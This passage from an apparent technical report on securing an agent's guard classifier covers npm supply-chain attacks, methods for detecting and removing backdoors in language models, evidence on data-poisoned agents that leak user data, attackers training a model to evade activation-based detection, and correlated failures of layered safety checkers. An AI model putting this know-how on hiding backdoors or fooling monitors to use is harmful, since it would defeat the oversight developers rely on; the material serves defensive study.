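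An attestation does not show what the malware did after installation. The attack also reached Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. The company's *Post incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* reports that the security firm Mandiant needed access to Grafana Labs' logs to investigate. Mandiant found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code Grafana Labs delivers to users.

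### Should authors sign packages themselves?

Some developers want authors to sign packages with their own keys, as Linux distributions have done since the 1990s. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) summarises a dispute about this on Hacker News. One commenter, lrvick, described buying the expired email domain of a package's only author for eight dollars. After a password reset, lrvick could have sent code to about 70,000 companies. Signing with an author's key would help here, because someone who takes over the author's email address does not get the key.

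Another commenter, acdha, replied that a compromised build system would sign malicious packages too. LiteLLM's October release supports this objection. The objection doesn't apply if the author signs each release on a separate device that holds the key, but an author who doesn't inspect the finished package could still sign malware. Authors can also lose their keys, and InfoQ reports that npm has declined to adopt author signing for a decade over concerns that it would deter contributors.

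### Inventories of components

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a piece of software and their versions. SBOMs for AI also list models. One example is ML-BOM, part of the CycloneDX standard, which Liu and Tsai describe as a list of a model's components.

An inventory is most useful after somebody discovers an attack. In March, a company with complete inventories could have searched them for the two malicious versions of LiteLLM, including copies installed as dependencies of other packages, instead of examining every machine.

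For the command reviewer, a useful inventory would include:

- the host program and the hook package, with all dependencies
- the hashes of the guard classifier's weights, adapters and chat template
- the name of any provider's model and the address of any relay

An inventory does not show whether a component is safe, and it can be out of date or incomplete. An inventory made when the guardrails-ai malware was installed would have listed version 0.10.1, but not the second program that the malware downloaded afterwards. An entry for a provider's model records only a name, so the inventory would stay the same if the provider silently changed the model.

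Inventories can also omit how a component was made. Liu and Tsai found that none of the specifications they examined required a record tying a quantized model to the calibration data used to make it. A draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force proposes recording the hashes of the original weights, the quantized model and the conversion tool. The draft is an individual proposal, not an adopted standard.

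### How long to wait before updating

Users can apply a cooldown on new versions, which PyPI recommends, without the publisher's cooperation. In the attacks Santos-Grueiro reconstructed, the malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day delay would have kept out 36 of the 41 releases, and a seven-day delay 40. The sample contains only discovered attacks.

Waiting before installing new releases would also have worked against the TanStack compromise, where the attestations did not help, because GitHub published its advisory less than five hours after the first malicious upload.

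Somebody still has to find the malware before the wait ends. StepSecurity's software found the TanStack malware, which suggests that automatic scanners can do part of this work.

The main drawback of delaying updates is that security fixes also arrive late. Suppose a flaw in the hook package lets an attacker bypass the command reviewer. Once the maintainers publish a fix, attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions, and a developer who waits seven days to update stays exposed during that time.

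Since July 2026, GitHub's Dependabot service has waited three days before proposing an ordinary software update, but it proposes security updates at once. The exception helps only if somebody has identified the release as a security fix, so if a maintainer repairs a flaw without announcing it, Dependabot will delay the fix like any other update.

By default, recent versions of pnpm wait one day before installing a new release, but they install it sooner if no older release meets the request. If developers set the delay themselves, it is strict, and pnpm may stop the installation instead. The strict setting is usually preferable for a safety tool, as long as someone can approve an urgent fix.

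### Guidance from GitHub and SLSA

GitHub, which owns npm, and the SLSA project have published industry guidance on supply-chain attacks. The guidance is not regulation, and it mainly covers packages and the pipelines that build them.

GitHub most strongly advises maintainers to remove long-lived credentials from their pipelines, for example by using trusted publishing. GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) also announced plans for staged publishing, which keeps a new version unpublished until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. GitHub introduced this feature in May 2026. It would probably have stopped the TanStack attacker, who stole a token from the pipeline but could not have used it to give that approval. But staged publishing is optional, and InfoQ reports that adoption is uneven.

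Other changes protect projects without any action by their maintainers. Since June, GitHub has limited less trusted workflows' ability to alter shared caches, which closes the route the TanStack attacker used. Version 12 of npm does not run installation scripts or fetch dependencies from git addresses unless the developer allows it. The TanStack malware relied on both. These npm settings would not stop malware that runs when a program imports the infected package.

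SLSA advises maintainers to give each workflow only the permissions it needs, pin the components of their pipelines by hash and choose a build service that prevents builds from accessing signing keys. It also suggests users consider independent rebuilders, who build packages from the same source on their own systems. A rebuilder would not have loaded TanStack's poisoned cache. If the build was reproducible, meaning that the same source always gives the same bytes, comparing the rebuilt package with the published one would have exposed the malware.

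## Testing a classifier for hidden behaviour

A guard classifier can contain a backdoor even if its signatures are valid and its build record is accurate, so a developer has to test the model itself to look for one. The usual accuracy test is poorly suited to this because a backdoor changes labels only when its trigger is present.

### Why an accuracy test misses a backdoor

Suppose the trigger appears in a share *p* of all inputs, and a tester draws *n* of them at random, each independently of the others. The chance that at least one contains the trigger is

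1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If one input in a million triggers the hidden behaviour, a tester who tries 10,000 random inputs has about a 1% chance of triggering it. The tester would need about three million inputs to raise that chance to 95%.

Real test sets are often worse than this because they contain many variations of the same few commands. If the attacker chooses a web address that nobody has used yet, *p* is zero, so no number of random inputs will help.

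Even a test that includes the trigger may not expose the hidden behaviour. A guard that labels 93% of 10,000 inputs correctly makes about 700 mistakes, and one more caused by the trigger would not stand out.

The calculation gives the probability that a tester will meet the trigger by chance. It doesn't predict how often the trigger will appear during an attack, because the attacker can put even a rare trigger in every command they want approved.

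### What the main methods need

Researchers have developed several ways to look for or remove a backdoor without waiting for its trigger to appear. Many of these methods use activations, the numbers that each layer of a model computes while processing an input.

| Method | What it does | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a trusted model | Finds inputs that the two models process differently | Weights, a clean related model and ordinary inputs |
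| Search for triggers | Looks for a small change that pushes many inputs towards one label | Weights, clean inputs and an idea of the trigger's form |
| Inspection of activations | Looks for unusual patterns inside the model | Weights, and often the poisoned training data or labelled examples of the bad behaviour |
| Further training or merging | Tries to overwrite the backdoor without finding it | Weights, and clean data or a second model |
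| Repeated queries | Combines the model's answers to altered versions of an input | Only queries, but the correct labels must follow a suitable pattern |

Neural Cleanse is a well-known method for finding triggers in image classifiers. It calculates the smallest change that would push inputs to each label, and raises an alarm if one label needs an unusually small change (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, 2026). It works well for a small patch in a picture but can miss a trigger spread over the whole image. It would also have little to compare in a guard whose only labels are "safe" and "unsafe".

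A provider's customers cannot see the weights, so they can use only the last method. The repeated comparisons that exposed altered relays can show that a model has changed, but not that the original was clean.

### Activation-matched fine-tuning

Most detectors require the tester to know something about the backdoor in advance. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried to avoid this by comparing the suspect model with a public model that they assumed to be clean. The method has four steps:

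1. The tester gives the suspect about 10,000 ordinary prompts and records its activations at the end of each prompt.
2. The tester fine-tunes the clean model until its activations on these prompts are as close as possible to the suspect's.
3. Both models receive a new and broader set of prompts.
4. The tester ranks the new prompts by how much the two models' activations differ.

If *s*ₗ(*x*) and *r*ₗ(*x*) are the activations of the suspect and the clean model in layer *l* for prompt *x*, the second step minimises

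(1/*N*) Σₓ Σₗ ‖*r*ₗ(*x*) − *s*ₗ(*x*)‖²

where *N* is the number of prompts. One of the two scores for the ranking is

Σₗ [1 − cos(*r*ₗ(*x*), *s*ₗ(*x*))]

This is zero when the activations point in the same direction in every layer.

The ordinary prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect model's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. The two models then differ most on prompts that contain the trigger or resemble it. The method is practical because a tester who doesn't know the trigger may still include a prompt on a related topic.

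Haselhorst and colleagues tested 12 models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table shows how many standard deviations the average score of each group of prompts lay above that of harmless prompts. A score above 1.645 is in the top 5%. The near misses resemble triggered prompts but should not set off the behaviour.

| Model and hidden behaviour | Prompts with the trigger | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
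| Qwen2.5: quotes a villain to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5: gives sexist answers to racist prompts | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5: makes romantic advances to distressed users | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5: shows a political slant to federal employees who ask about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Llama 2: writes hateful text after a code word | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| BEEAR-5: drops its safety rules after lines from Shakespeare | 205.1 | 33.2 |
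| Llama 2, two models: drop their safety rules after a secret string | 64.6 and 95.1 | 8.2 and 5.9 |
| Gemma 2: answers multiple-choice questions badly without a password | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| OLMo 3: cheats on coding tests | 22.5 | 8.6 |
| Qwen2.5: treats topics sensitive in China differently | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek: treats topics sensitive in China differently | 0.9 | −0.3 |

All eight models with deliberate backdoors scored far above the threshold. But a real tester has no prompts containing the trigger, so the ranking of other prompts matters more. To test this ranking, Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of ten prompts each. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without any information about the backdoors, although the researchers chose a few topics close to the triggers.

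For the first model, ordinary questions about Harry Potter scored about 6. For the model with the code word, phrases such as "you are now deployed" ranked highest, although none of them produced the hateful text. A person reading the top of either list would have had a good clue to the hidden behaviour.

The method couldn't reveal the secret strings in the two Llama 2 models. Requests for help with explosives and cyberattacks ranked highest instead, which suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals. Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect the method to locate an arbitrary string from ordinary prompts. This seriously limits its use on guard classifiers, because a rare word makes an effective trigger.

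The results also depend on the choice of clean model. When the researchers compared two of the backdoored Qwen models with a clean Llama model, the scores for triggered prompts fell from 10.4 to 3.0 for one and from 7.7 to 4.0 for the other, and few or none of the ten highest-ranked groups were relevant.

None of the 12 models was a guard classifier. To test one, a team would probably need a clean model built on the same base. The team would also have to include ordinary harmful examples among the matching prompts, or the guard's normal reaction to harmful text could look like hidden behaviour.

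### An attacker who knows about the test

Haselhorst and colleagues also simulated an attacker who trains the suspect model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. They did this only for the Harry Potter backdoor. The table shows the results when the attacker did this training on both near misses and ordinary instructions.

| Strength of the pressure | How often the backdoor worked | Score of the Harry Potter group | Its rank among 518 groups |
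|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 3.24 | 1 |
| 10 | 48% | 1.64 | 31 |
| 25 | 31% | 2.06 | 22 |
| 50 | 13% | 0.91 | 86 |

The researchers conclude that an attacker cannot hide the signal without losing the backdoor. In the second row, however, the score fell just below the top-5% threshold while the backdoor still worked almost half the time, which may be enough for an attacker who can try several commands.

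However, this backdoor also went off in 8% of cases when it shouldn't have, so ordinary users might have noticed it. The scores also appear to measure plain distance between activations, which separated this topic less sharply than the direction-based score. The paper calls this part of its analysis preliminary.

### Searching for memorised triggers

The Trigger-in-the-Haystack scanner, published by Bullwinkel and colleagues in 2026, relies on language models' tendency to memorise training examples. According to Haselhorst and colleagues, it collects text from the suspect model because that text may include poisoned examples. It then looks for signs of a backdoor in the model's output probabilities and in its attention heads, the parts that determine which words influence each other. The tester doesn't need to know the trigger or train anything, but does need access to the model's internals.

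Haselhorst and colleagues tried the sampling step on their Harry Potter model. Only one of 512 short texts was related to the backdoor, though their own score ranked it second. This was a small trial of one step, so it is weak evidence of how well the whole scanner works. The scanner could not sample text from a guard classifier that only returns labels.

### Backdoors that survive clean training

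A team that can't find a backdoor could try to erase it by training the model further on clean data. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri et al., 2025) tested this on AI agents that leaked user data when a trigger was present.

Both agents were heavily poisoned at the start, with poisoned examples making up half of the training data for the agent that used customer-service tools and a quarter for the agent that used websites. After further training on thousands of clean examples, attacks still succeeded more than 90% of the time against the customer-service agent and 100% of the time against the web agent. The web agent's clean data came from the same collection as its original training data, with the poisoned examples removed.

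By contrast, the judge that Tong and colleagues trained further lost most of its backdoor. The models, tasks and amounts of poison all differed, so neither result predicts what would happen to a particular guard classifier.

Reinforcement learning did not help either. Boisvert and colleagues trained a customer-service agent on data that was 5% poisoned, then rewarded it for completing 200 clean tasks. Its task success rate rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, but the attack success rate only fell from 99.7% to 99.6%. The trigger never appeared in the reinforcement learning tasks, so the agent was never penalised for leaking data.

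Four guard models also screened the training data before the agents learned from it. When the attacker had edited the data directly, no guard flagged more than 7.8% of the poisoned examples. The guard that flagged the most poisoned examples also wrongly flagged 51.8% of the harmless customer-service examples, because these contained addresses and card numbers.

One guard, AprielGuard, did better when the poison came from hidden instructions on web pages, catching 69.3% of those examples with no false alarms. That would still have left more than 370 of the 1,242 poisoned examples, and in another test 225 were enough for the attack to begin to work.

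Another defence, Watch the Weights, compares a fine-tuned model with its base model and finds the main directions in which the weights have changed. It then measures how strongly normal inputs activate these directions and flags inputs whose activations fall outside that range. It flagged every attack, but also 97% of harmless customer-service tasks and 100% of harmless web tasks. Boisvert and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the sample of normal inputs, which differed too much from the test tasks, so a more closely matched sample might have given a better result.

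### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* whether a skilled attacker could defeat every test. They imagined a bank that pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount.

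Let *h* be a classifier from honest training and *h*′ one from the attacker's training. A test *D* examines a classifier and returns 1 if it suspects a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test that runs in a feasible time, the difference

|Pr[*D*(*h*′) = 1] − Pr[*D*(*h*) = 1]|

is negligible. In other words, the test raises the alarm about equally often for both kinds of classifier. "Feasible" means polynomial time: the running time may grow only as a fixed power of the model's size.

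Goldwasser and colleagues proved two main results:

| | Tester can only send queries | Tester also sees the weights and training data |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers covered | Any | Two simple types with one hidden layer |
| Assumption | Some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points), or about patterns hidden in noise, are infeasible to solve |

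In the first result, the classifier behaves differently only when an input contains a valid digital signature, so a tester without the key would have to forge a signature to find such an input. Someone who inspected the weights might find the part that checks signatures. In the second result, the attacker interferes only with the random numbers used in training, and even someone who inspected the weights couldn't detect the backdoor.

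These results show that an attacker can build undetectable backdoors in certain ways. They don't show that every practical backdoor escapes detection, or that ordinary data poisoning produces undetectable ones. Goldwasser and colleagues think poisoning would probably leave detectable traces. Their stronger result, which they call a proof of concept, doesn't cover the many trained layers of a modern guard classifier.

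A real tester may also have more evidence than the definition allows, such as an earlier clean copy of the model or a triggered input from an actual attack. In the stronger construction, anyone who works out the trigger from one triggered input can apply it to any other input.

But the first result applies to any classifier. If its assumption holds, as most cryptographers believe, no feasible set of queries can prove that a model from an untrusted supplier has no backdoor.

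Later papers study models closer to those used in practice, but their results come with important conditions. Choudhary and colleagues claim to prove that backdoors can be undetectable in larger image classifiers, but they compare the backdoored model with a copy to which they added noise, not with the original. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues criticise that comparison, but they only conjecture that their own backdoors are undetectable when the tester has no clean model.

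Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that even unlimited computing power would barely help to detect their backdoors in certain deep networks. The first layer of these networks must consist of fixed random numbers, which is not normally the case in language models. The paper also describes an earlier method that covers language models but depends on a cryptographic technique far too slow for practical use.

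### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. The defence builds on an old method for correcting faulty programs.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo *n* but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To find *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, asks the program for *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then has it add the two results, which cancels out the *u*. All three answers are right in at least about 55% of attempts, so after many attempts with different values of *u*, the majority answer is almost certainly right. An attacker who has prepared a false answer for *x* + *y* gains little, because the program almost never receives that question.

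The researchers prove that similar methods work for classifiers and other models if the correct answers nearly follow certain simple rules, such as a linear function, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. The methods need only queries and, in some cases, correctly labelled examples. But nobody has shown that such a rule separates safe shell commands from dangerous ones, so the proof does not cover the command reviewer.

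A simpler defence, which the 2022 paper analyses, adds random noise to an input several times and averages the model's outputs. It works only if the noise is large compared with the change the trigger makes. An attacker who knows the amount of noise can choose a larger trigger, or make the model give wrong answers for everything close to a chosen input.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) examines how hard it is to defend a model against a backdoor when the attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger. With unlimited computing power, defending a model is as hard as learning its task. When computing power is realistically limited, defence is easier than learning, but it becomes impossible for models complex enough for the workings of their calculations to be hidden.

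In theory, further training can also fail to remove hidden behaviour. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that an attacker can modify any neural network so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent, the standard training method, no longer changes it. A developer would probably notice, since the model would learn nothing from the new data.

### What a small team can test

A small team that has downloaded a guard classifier for its command reviewer can still run several useful tests. The last column of the table shows how much the team can claim if a test finds nothing.

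| Test | What the team needs | What a clean result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Check 10,000 random commands from its own logs | Queries and people to check the labels | A trigger probably appears in fewer than 3 in 10,000 of its ordinary commands |
| Insert possible triggers into dangerous commands | Queries and a list of candidates | None of the listed candidates works on these commands |
| Compare the guard with another supplier's guard during daily use | Queries to both | No suspicious disagreement has appeared so far |
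| Activation-matched fine-tuning | Weights, a clean related model and enough computing power for a short training run | None of the tested topics stood out |

The figure in the first row comes from the sampling formula. If 3 in 10,000 commands contained the trigger, a random sample of 10,000 would include at least one such command about 95% of the time. The claim also assumes that reviewers checking the labels would recognise the resulting error as more than an ordinary mistake.

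For the second test, 20 dangerous commands would be enough to make the effect obvious if the backdoor is as strong as the one Tong and colleagues planted in their guard and its trigger is on the list of candidate triggers. The team should therefore focus on building that list. Good candidates are the parts of a command that an outsider can choose, such as web addresses, package names and file names.

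Comparing two guards in daily use can reveal a backdoor that earlier tests missed, because an attacker who uses the backdoor has to supply the trigger. The guards will often disagree because of ordinary mistakes, so the team could review only the commands that the downloaded guard labels "low risk" and the other labels "high risk". The two should not share a base model or training data, since they might then share a backdoor.

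Before using any detector, the team can test it on a guard they trust and on a copy of that guard in which they have planted a harmless backdoor. Testing on the trusted guard shows how many false alarms to expect, and would have exposed the problem with Watch the Weights. The team can then check whether the detector finds the planted backdoor, though an attacker may have used a different kind.

Haselhorst and colleagues warn that a clean result does not prove a model has no hidden behaviour. The testing team can truthfully say which tests it ran on which version and that it found no backdoor. A new checkpoint, adapter or chat template needs new tests.

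## Whether a safety tool adds more risk than it removes

Even a developer who checks signatures and tests the classifier may end up with a compromised command reviewer. Whether the tool is still worth installing depends on how much harm it prevents and how much harm it could do if an attacker controlled it.

### The case against installing one

The argument that a safety tool can make a system less safe has four premises:

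1. The tool must see sensitive material.
2. It needs the power to block or change actions.
3. Its parts come from outsiders.
4. People relax their own checks once they have installed it.

A safety tool's access, power and outside suppliers all enlarge the system's attack surface, the points through which an attacker can get in. Less careful checking by people who rely on the tool would add risk even if nobody attacked it.

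The command reviewer reads every command, and some commands contain passwords. Antivirus products also need broad access, as CyberScoop notes, and attackers target such products. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted the flaws that attackers exploited in 2025 before a fix was available. Of the 43 in business technology, 21 were in security and networking products. This doesn't show that security products are riskier than other software, because the count includes network equipment and doesn't measure how many products were in use or how many attacks they stopped. A tool can also read passwords without much harm if it has no way to send data out.

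In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike showed the danger of giving a security tool too much power. CrowdStrike's software ran in the Windows kernel, the part of the operating system that controls everything else. Microsoft's *Windows security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) traces the resulting crash to a memory error in CrowdStrike's driver. Stanford FSI's *How Microsoft Can Improve Trust Following Global IT Outage* reports that the outage took down 8.5 million devices and grounded air travel, and Geller, a reporter at Cybersecurity Dive, puts the damage at billions of dollars. This was an accident, but an attacker who controlled the same updates could have done at least as much damage.

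Much of that power was optional, though. Anscombe, a specialist quoted by CIO Dive, said the outage would probably have been far less severe if the process had run in user mode, as ordinary applications do. The command reviewer doesn't need full account permissions either.

As the Trivy case shows, a security tool from an outside supplier can spread an attack. The problem predates AI safety tools. *From Malware Signatures to Anti-Virus Assisted Attacks* (2016) lists vulnerabilities that a researcher had found in products from ESET, Kaspersky, AVG and FireEye. But *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) warns against judging security by attack surface alone, because uninstalling a security program reduces the surface without necessarily making the system safer. The developer also relies on outsiders for the agent and its packages, so the relevant question is how much risk the command reviewer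 adds.

The evidence that people check agents less carefully after installing a safety tool is indirect. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that developers who watch an agent's output and interrupt it when necessary review its approval requests less closely. This suggests that one kind of supervision may replace another, but it doesn't show that installing a safety tool has this effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave them too little information, with some reports in both groups.

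If people barely check to begin with, they lose little protection when a safety tool leads them to check less. In Anthropic's study, testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so this was not a controlled experiment, and a model graded the harm.

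People look more closely at plans than at individual permission requests. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of the permission requests. A tool that made them stop reading plans could therefore do more damage than one that replaced routine prompts. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Asking people to review more actions is not a good remedy. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a guard that sends a person five hundred actions a day can be less safe than one that sends five, because the reviewer gets tired and starts approving everything.

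The four premises show that a safety tool can do more harm than good. Whether it usually does depends on the size of each effect, which the premises don't establish.

### A worked example

A simple model compares the harm the tool prevents with the harm it causes if someone compromises it:

net yearly benefit = (1 − *q*)·*h*·*c*·*L* − *q*·*M*

All the figures in this example are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
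|---|---|---|
| *h* | Yearly chance that the agent proposes a harmful action | 0.05 |
| *c* | Share of harmful actions the tool catches | 0.8 |
| *L* | Cost of a harmful action that goes ahead | 100,000 |
| *q* | Yearly chance that someone compromises the tool | 0.01 |
| *M* | Cost of a compromise | 500,000 |

The tool prevents an average loss of 0.99 × 0.05 × 0.8 × 100,000 = 3,960 a year, but compromises cause an average loss of 0.01 × 500,000 = 5,000. The net benefit is −1,040, so this developer would be better off without the tool, even though it catches four out of five harmful actions and has a 99% chance of not being compromised during the year.

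Now suppose the developer limits the tool's permissions so that a compromise costs only 50,000. The average cost of compromises falls to 500 and the net benefit rises to +3,460. Reducing the chance of compromise to a tenth has almost the same effect:

| | *q* = 1% | *q* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| *M* = 500,000 | −1,040 | +3,496 |
| *M* = 50,000 | +3,460 | +3,946 |

*q* is the hardest number to estimate. The developer can instead calculate the value at which the tool breaks even, *hcL* ÷ (*hcL* + *M*), and ask whether the real value is likely to be higher. The break-even value is about 0.8% with full permissions and 7.4% with limited ones. A developer who can't tell whether *q* is 0.5% or 2% can still conclude that the tool removes more risk than it adds if its permissions are limited, because both values are below 7.4%.

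### What the model leaves out

The formula treats everything the tool catches as a gain, although the developer might have caught some of it without help. Let *b* be the share of harmful actions the developer used to catch, and suppose they stop checking entirely once they have the tool. The net benefit becomes

*h*·*L*·[(1 − *q*)·*c* − *b*] − *q*·*M*

If *b* is 13.6%, the rate for Anthropic's testers, the benefit with limited permissions falls from 3,460 to 2,780. For a careful reviewer who catches 70%, the benefit is −40. So the same tool can help a hurried developer and slightly harm a careful one who comes to rely on it.

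The model also assumes that harmful actions and compromises are unrelated. An attacker who has compromised the command reviewer may also get the agent to propose a harmful command, and *M* must then include the harm from that command. The factor (1 − *q*) removes a whole year's protection after any compromise, but the malicious packages of 2026 were available for hours. A backdoored classifier could remain in use for much longer than a year.

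An average can obscure a small chance of a disastrous loss. A large company can absorb a 1% chance of losing 500,000, but that loss might close a small company. In this example, *M* also covers only the developer's own losses. If the attacker steals a publishing token and uses it to infect the developer's customers, most of the damage falls on people who had no say in installing the tool.

Finally, the model omits the price of the tool, the delay it causes, false alarms and accidental failures like CrowdStrike's.

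### Designs that reduce the damage

One way to limit the command reviewer's permissions is to reduce its hook to a few lines that pass the command to a separate account, where the rest of the tool runs without access to the developer's files. Microsoft recommends a similar split for Windows security products. Neowin's *Microsoft finally explains the root cause behind CrowdStrike outage* describes this split as a minimal sensor in the kernel that collects data and enforces decisions, while updates and content parsing run in user mode. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced a private preview of a platform that lets antivirus products run outside the kernel.

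Fewer permissions can make a tool less effective. In Dark Reading's *Microsoft Talks Kernel Drivers Post CrowdStrike Outage* (2024), Microsoft's David Weston says that security vendors have to weigh the risks of kernel mode against visibility and resistance to tampering. A classifier may also need information about its surroundings. After tests by the AI safety company Apollo Research, Anthropic improved its auto mode classifier mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public. The classifier then missed 7% of Apollo's synthetic attacks, down from 12%. In the invented example, catching five percentage points more would be worth about 250 a year. With *q* at 1%, the extra access would add more risk than it removed if it raised the cost of a compromise by more than about 25,000.

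A sandbox without network access prevents a hostile checker from sending out what it reads or downloading more malware, as the guardrails-ai release did. This works for a guard classifier on the developer's own machine but not for a provider's model. The developer needs a computer that can run the classifier and another way to bring in updates. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. That comment is about agents, which do many different things. A checker that only turns a command into a label should be easier to confine.

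Credentials should stay out of the checker where possible. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an unsupervised agent have at most two of three properties in a session: it processes untrustworthy input, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. Meta wrote the rule to limit prompt injection, but it also suits a command reviewer that calls a provider's model. Such a reviewer has to read commands an attacker may have influenced and has to use the network, so it should not have access to sensitive systems or private data.

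The reviewer would still need an API key for the provider. A small separate program could hold the key and add it to each request, but somebody has to maintain that program, and it becomes another target. The developer could also remove passwords from commands before the reviewer sees them, but this might remove a detail that mattered to the label.

None of these measures stops a confined classifier from returning a false "low risk". Fixed deny rules, which Claude Code applies before its auto mode classifier, limit the consequences because they block certain actions whatever the classifier returns. Anthropic also describes "hard denies", which are actions the classifier is designed never to approve, such as sending secrets to an outside service. These would protect less against a compromised classifier, because the classifier itself applies them.

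*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates each proposed action into logical formulas. A solver (a program that checks whether formulas can all be true together) compares them with a fixed set of safety rules, and the system blocks any action that contradicts the rules. In two test scenarios, one about money transfers and one about stolen company data, no attack succeeded and the system blocked no legitimate action. The core check took 0.44 milliseconds on average in the money-transfer scenario. The guarantee holds only if every action passes through the check and nobody has tampered with the solver, the rules or the translation, so a compromised solver package would break it.

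Rules also cover only the dangers somebody has thought of, and strict ones block legitimate work. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes a trade-off between the effort permission systems require from users and the security they provide. Users often choose convenience. Anthropic reports that nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule to allow shell commands, and that many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. An employer may therefore have to write the deny rules.

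Using fewer dependencies lowers *q*. If a tool has *n* dependencies and each has an independent yearly chance *p* of a compromise, then

*q* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 0.02%, an invented figure, fifty dependencies give a *q* of about 1% and five give about 0.1%. Real dependencies are not equally risky, so removing one with careless maintainers may help more than removing ten others. The drawback is that the tool's developers have to write and maintain the replacement code themselves. Shell commands are hard to parse correctly, and a home-made parser could let through commands that a well-tested library would have recognised.

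### When two checkers fail together

A developer could require two checkers to approve each command. Suppose each lets through 1% of dangerous commands. If their failures are independent, both let the same command through only 0.01% of the time. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two checkers that examine the same input:

chance that both fail = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

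Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates, and ρ is the correlation between the failures. ρ is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if the checkers always fail on the same inputs.

| Correlation (ρ) | Chance that both fail, if each fails 1% of the time |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 0.2 | 0.21% |
| 0.56 | 0.56% |
| 1 | 1% |

Two checkers whose failures have a correlation of only 0.2 are about 21 times as likely to fail together as two independent checkers. If they share a provider, a base model or a package, and all their failures come from that shared part, the second checker adds no protection.

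Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random choices would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

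Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Kohli converts the average correlation φ between *k* judges into an equivalent number of independent judges:

*k* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1)φ]

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind would never raise that number above about 2.6. Some of the answers counted as errors may be reasonable disagreements, because Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer.

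Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models as judges that had to choose the better of two responses. The table shows the results for 300 pairs from the study's safety data set.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 71% | 0.60 | 68.0% |
| Three Gemini models | 65% | 0.32 | 65.3% |
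| Five small open-weight models | 65% | 0.29 | 69.0% |
| Six leading and five open-weight models | 67% | 0.25 | 71.3% |

The three leading models came from different providers but had the most closely correlated errors, and their majority vote was slightly less accurate than the three models were on average. Combining them with weaker models gave the best vote on this data, though with only 300 pairs, differences of two or three points could be due to chance. On a more general data set, the three leading models voting alone did best, scoring 93.3% against the mixed group's 91.5%, so adding weaker models for variety can also reduce accuracy.

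These studies used questions and comparisons, not shell commands, and the correlations may be different for checkers that fail only 1% of the time. They are still good evidence against assuming that models from different makers fail independently.

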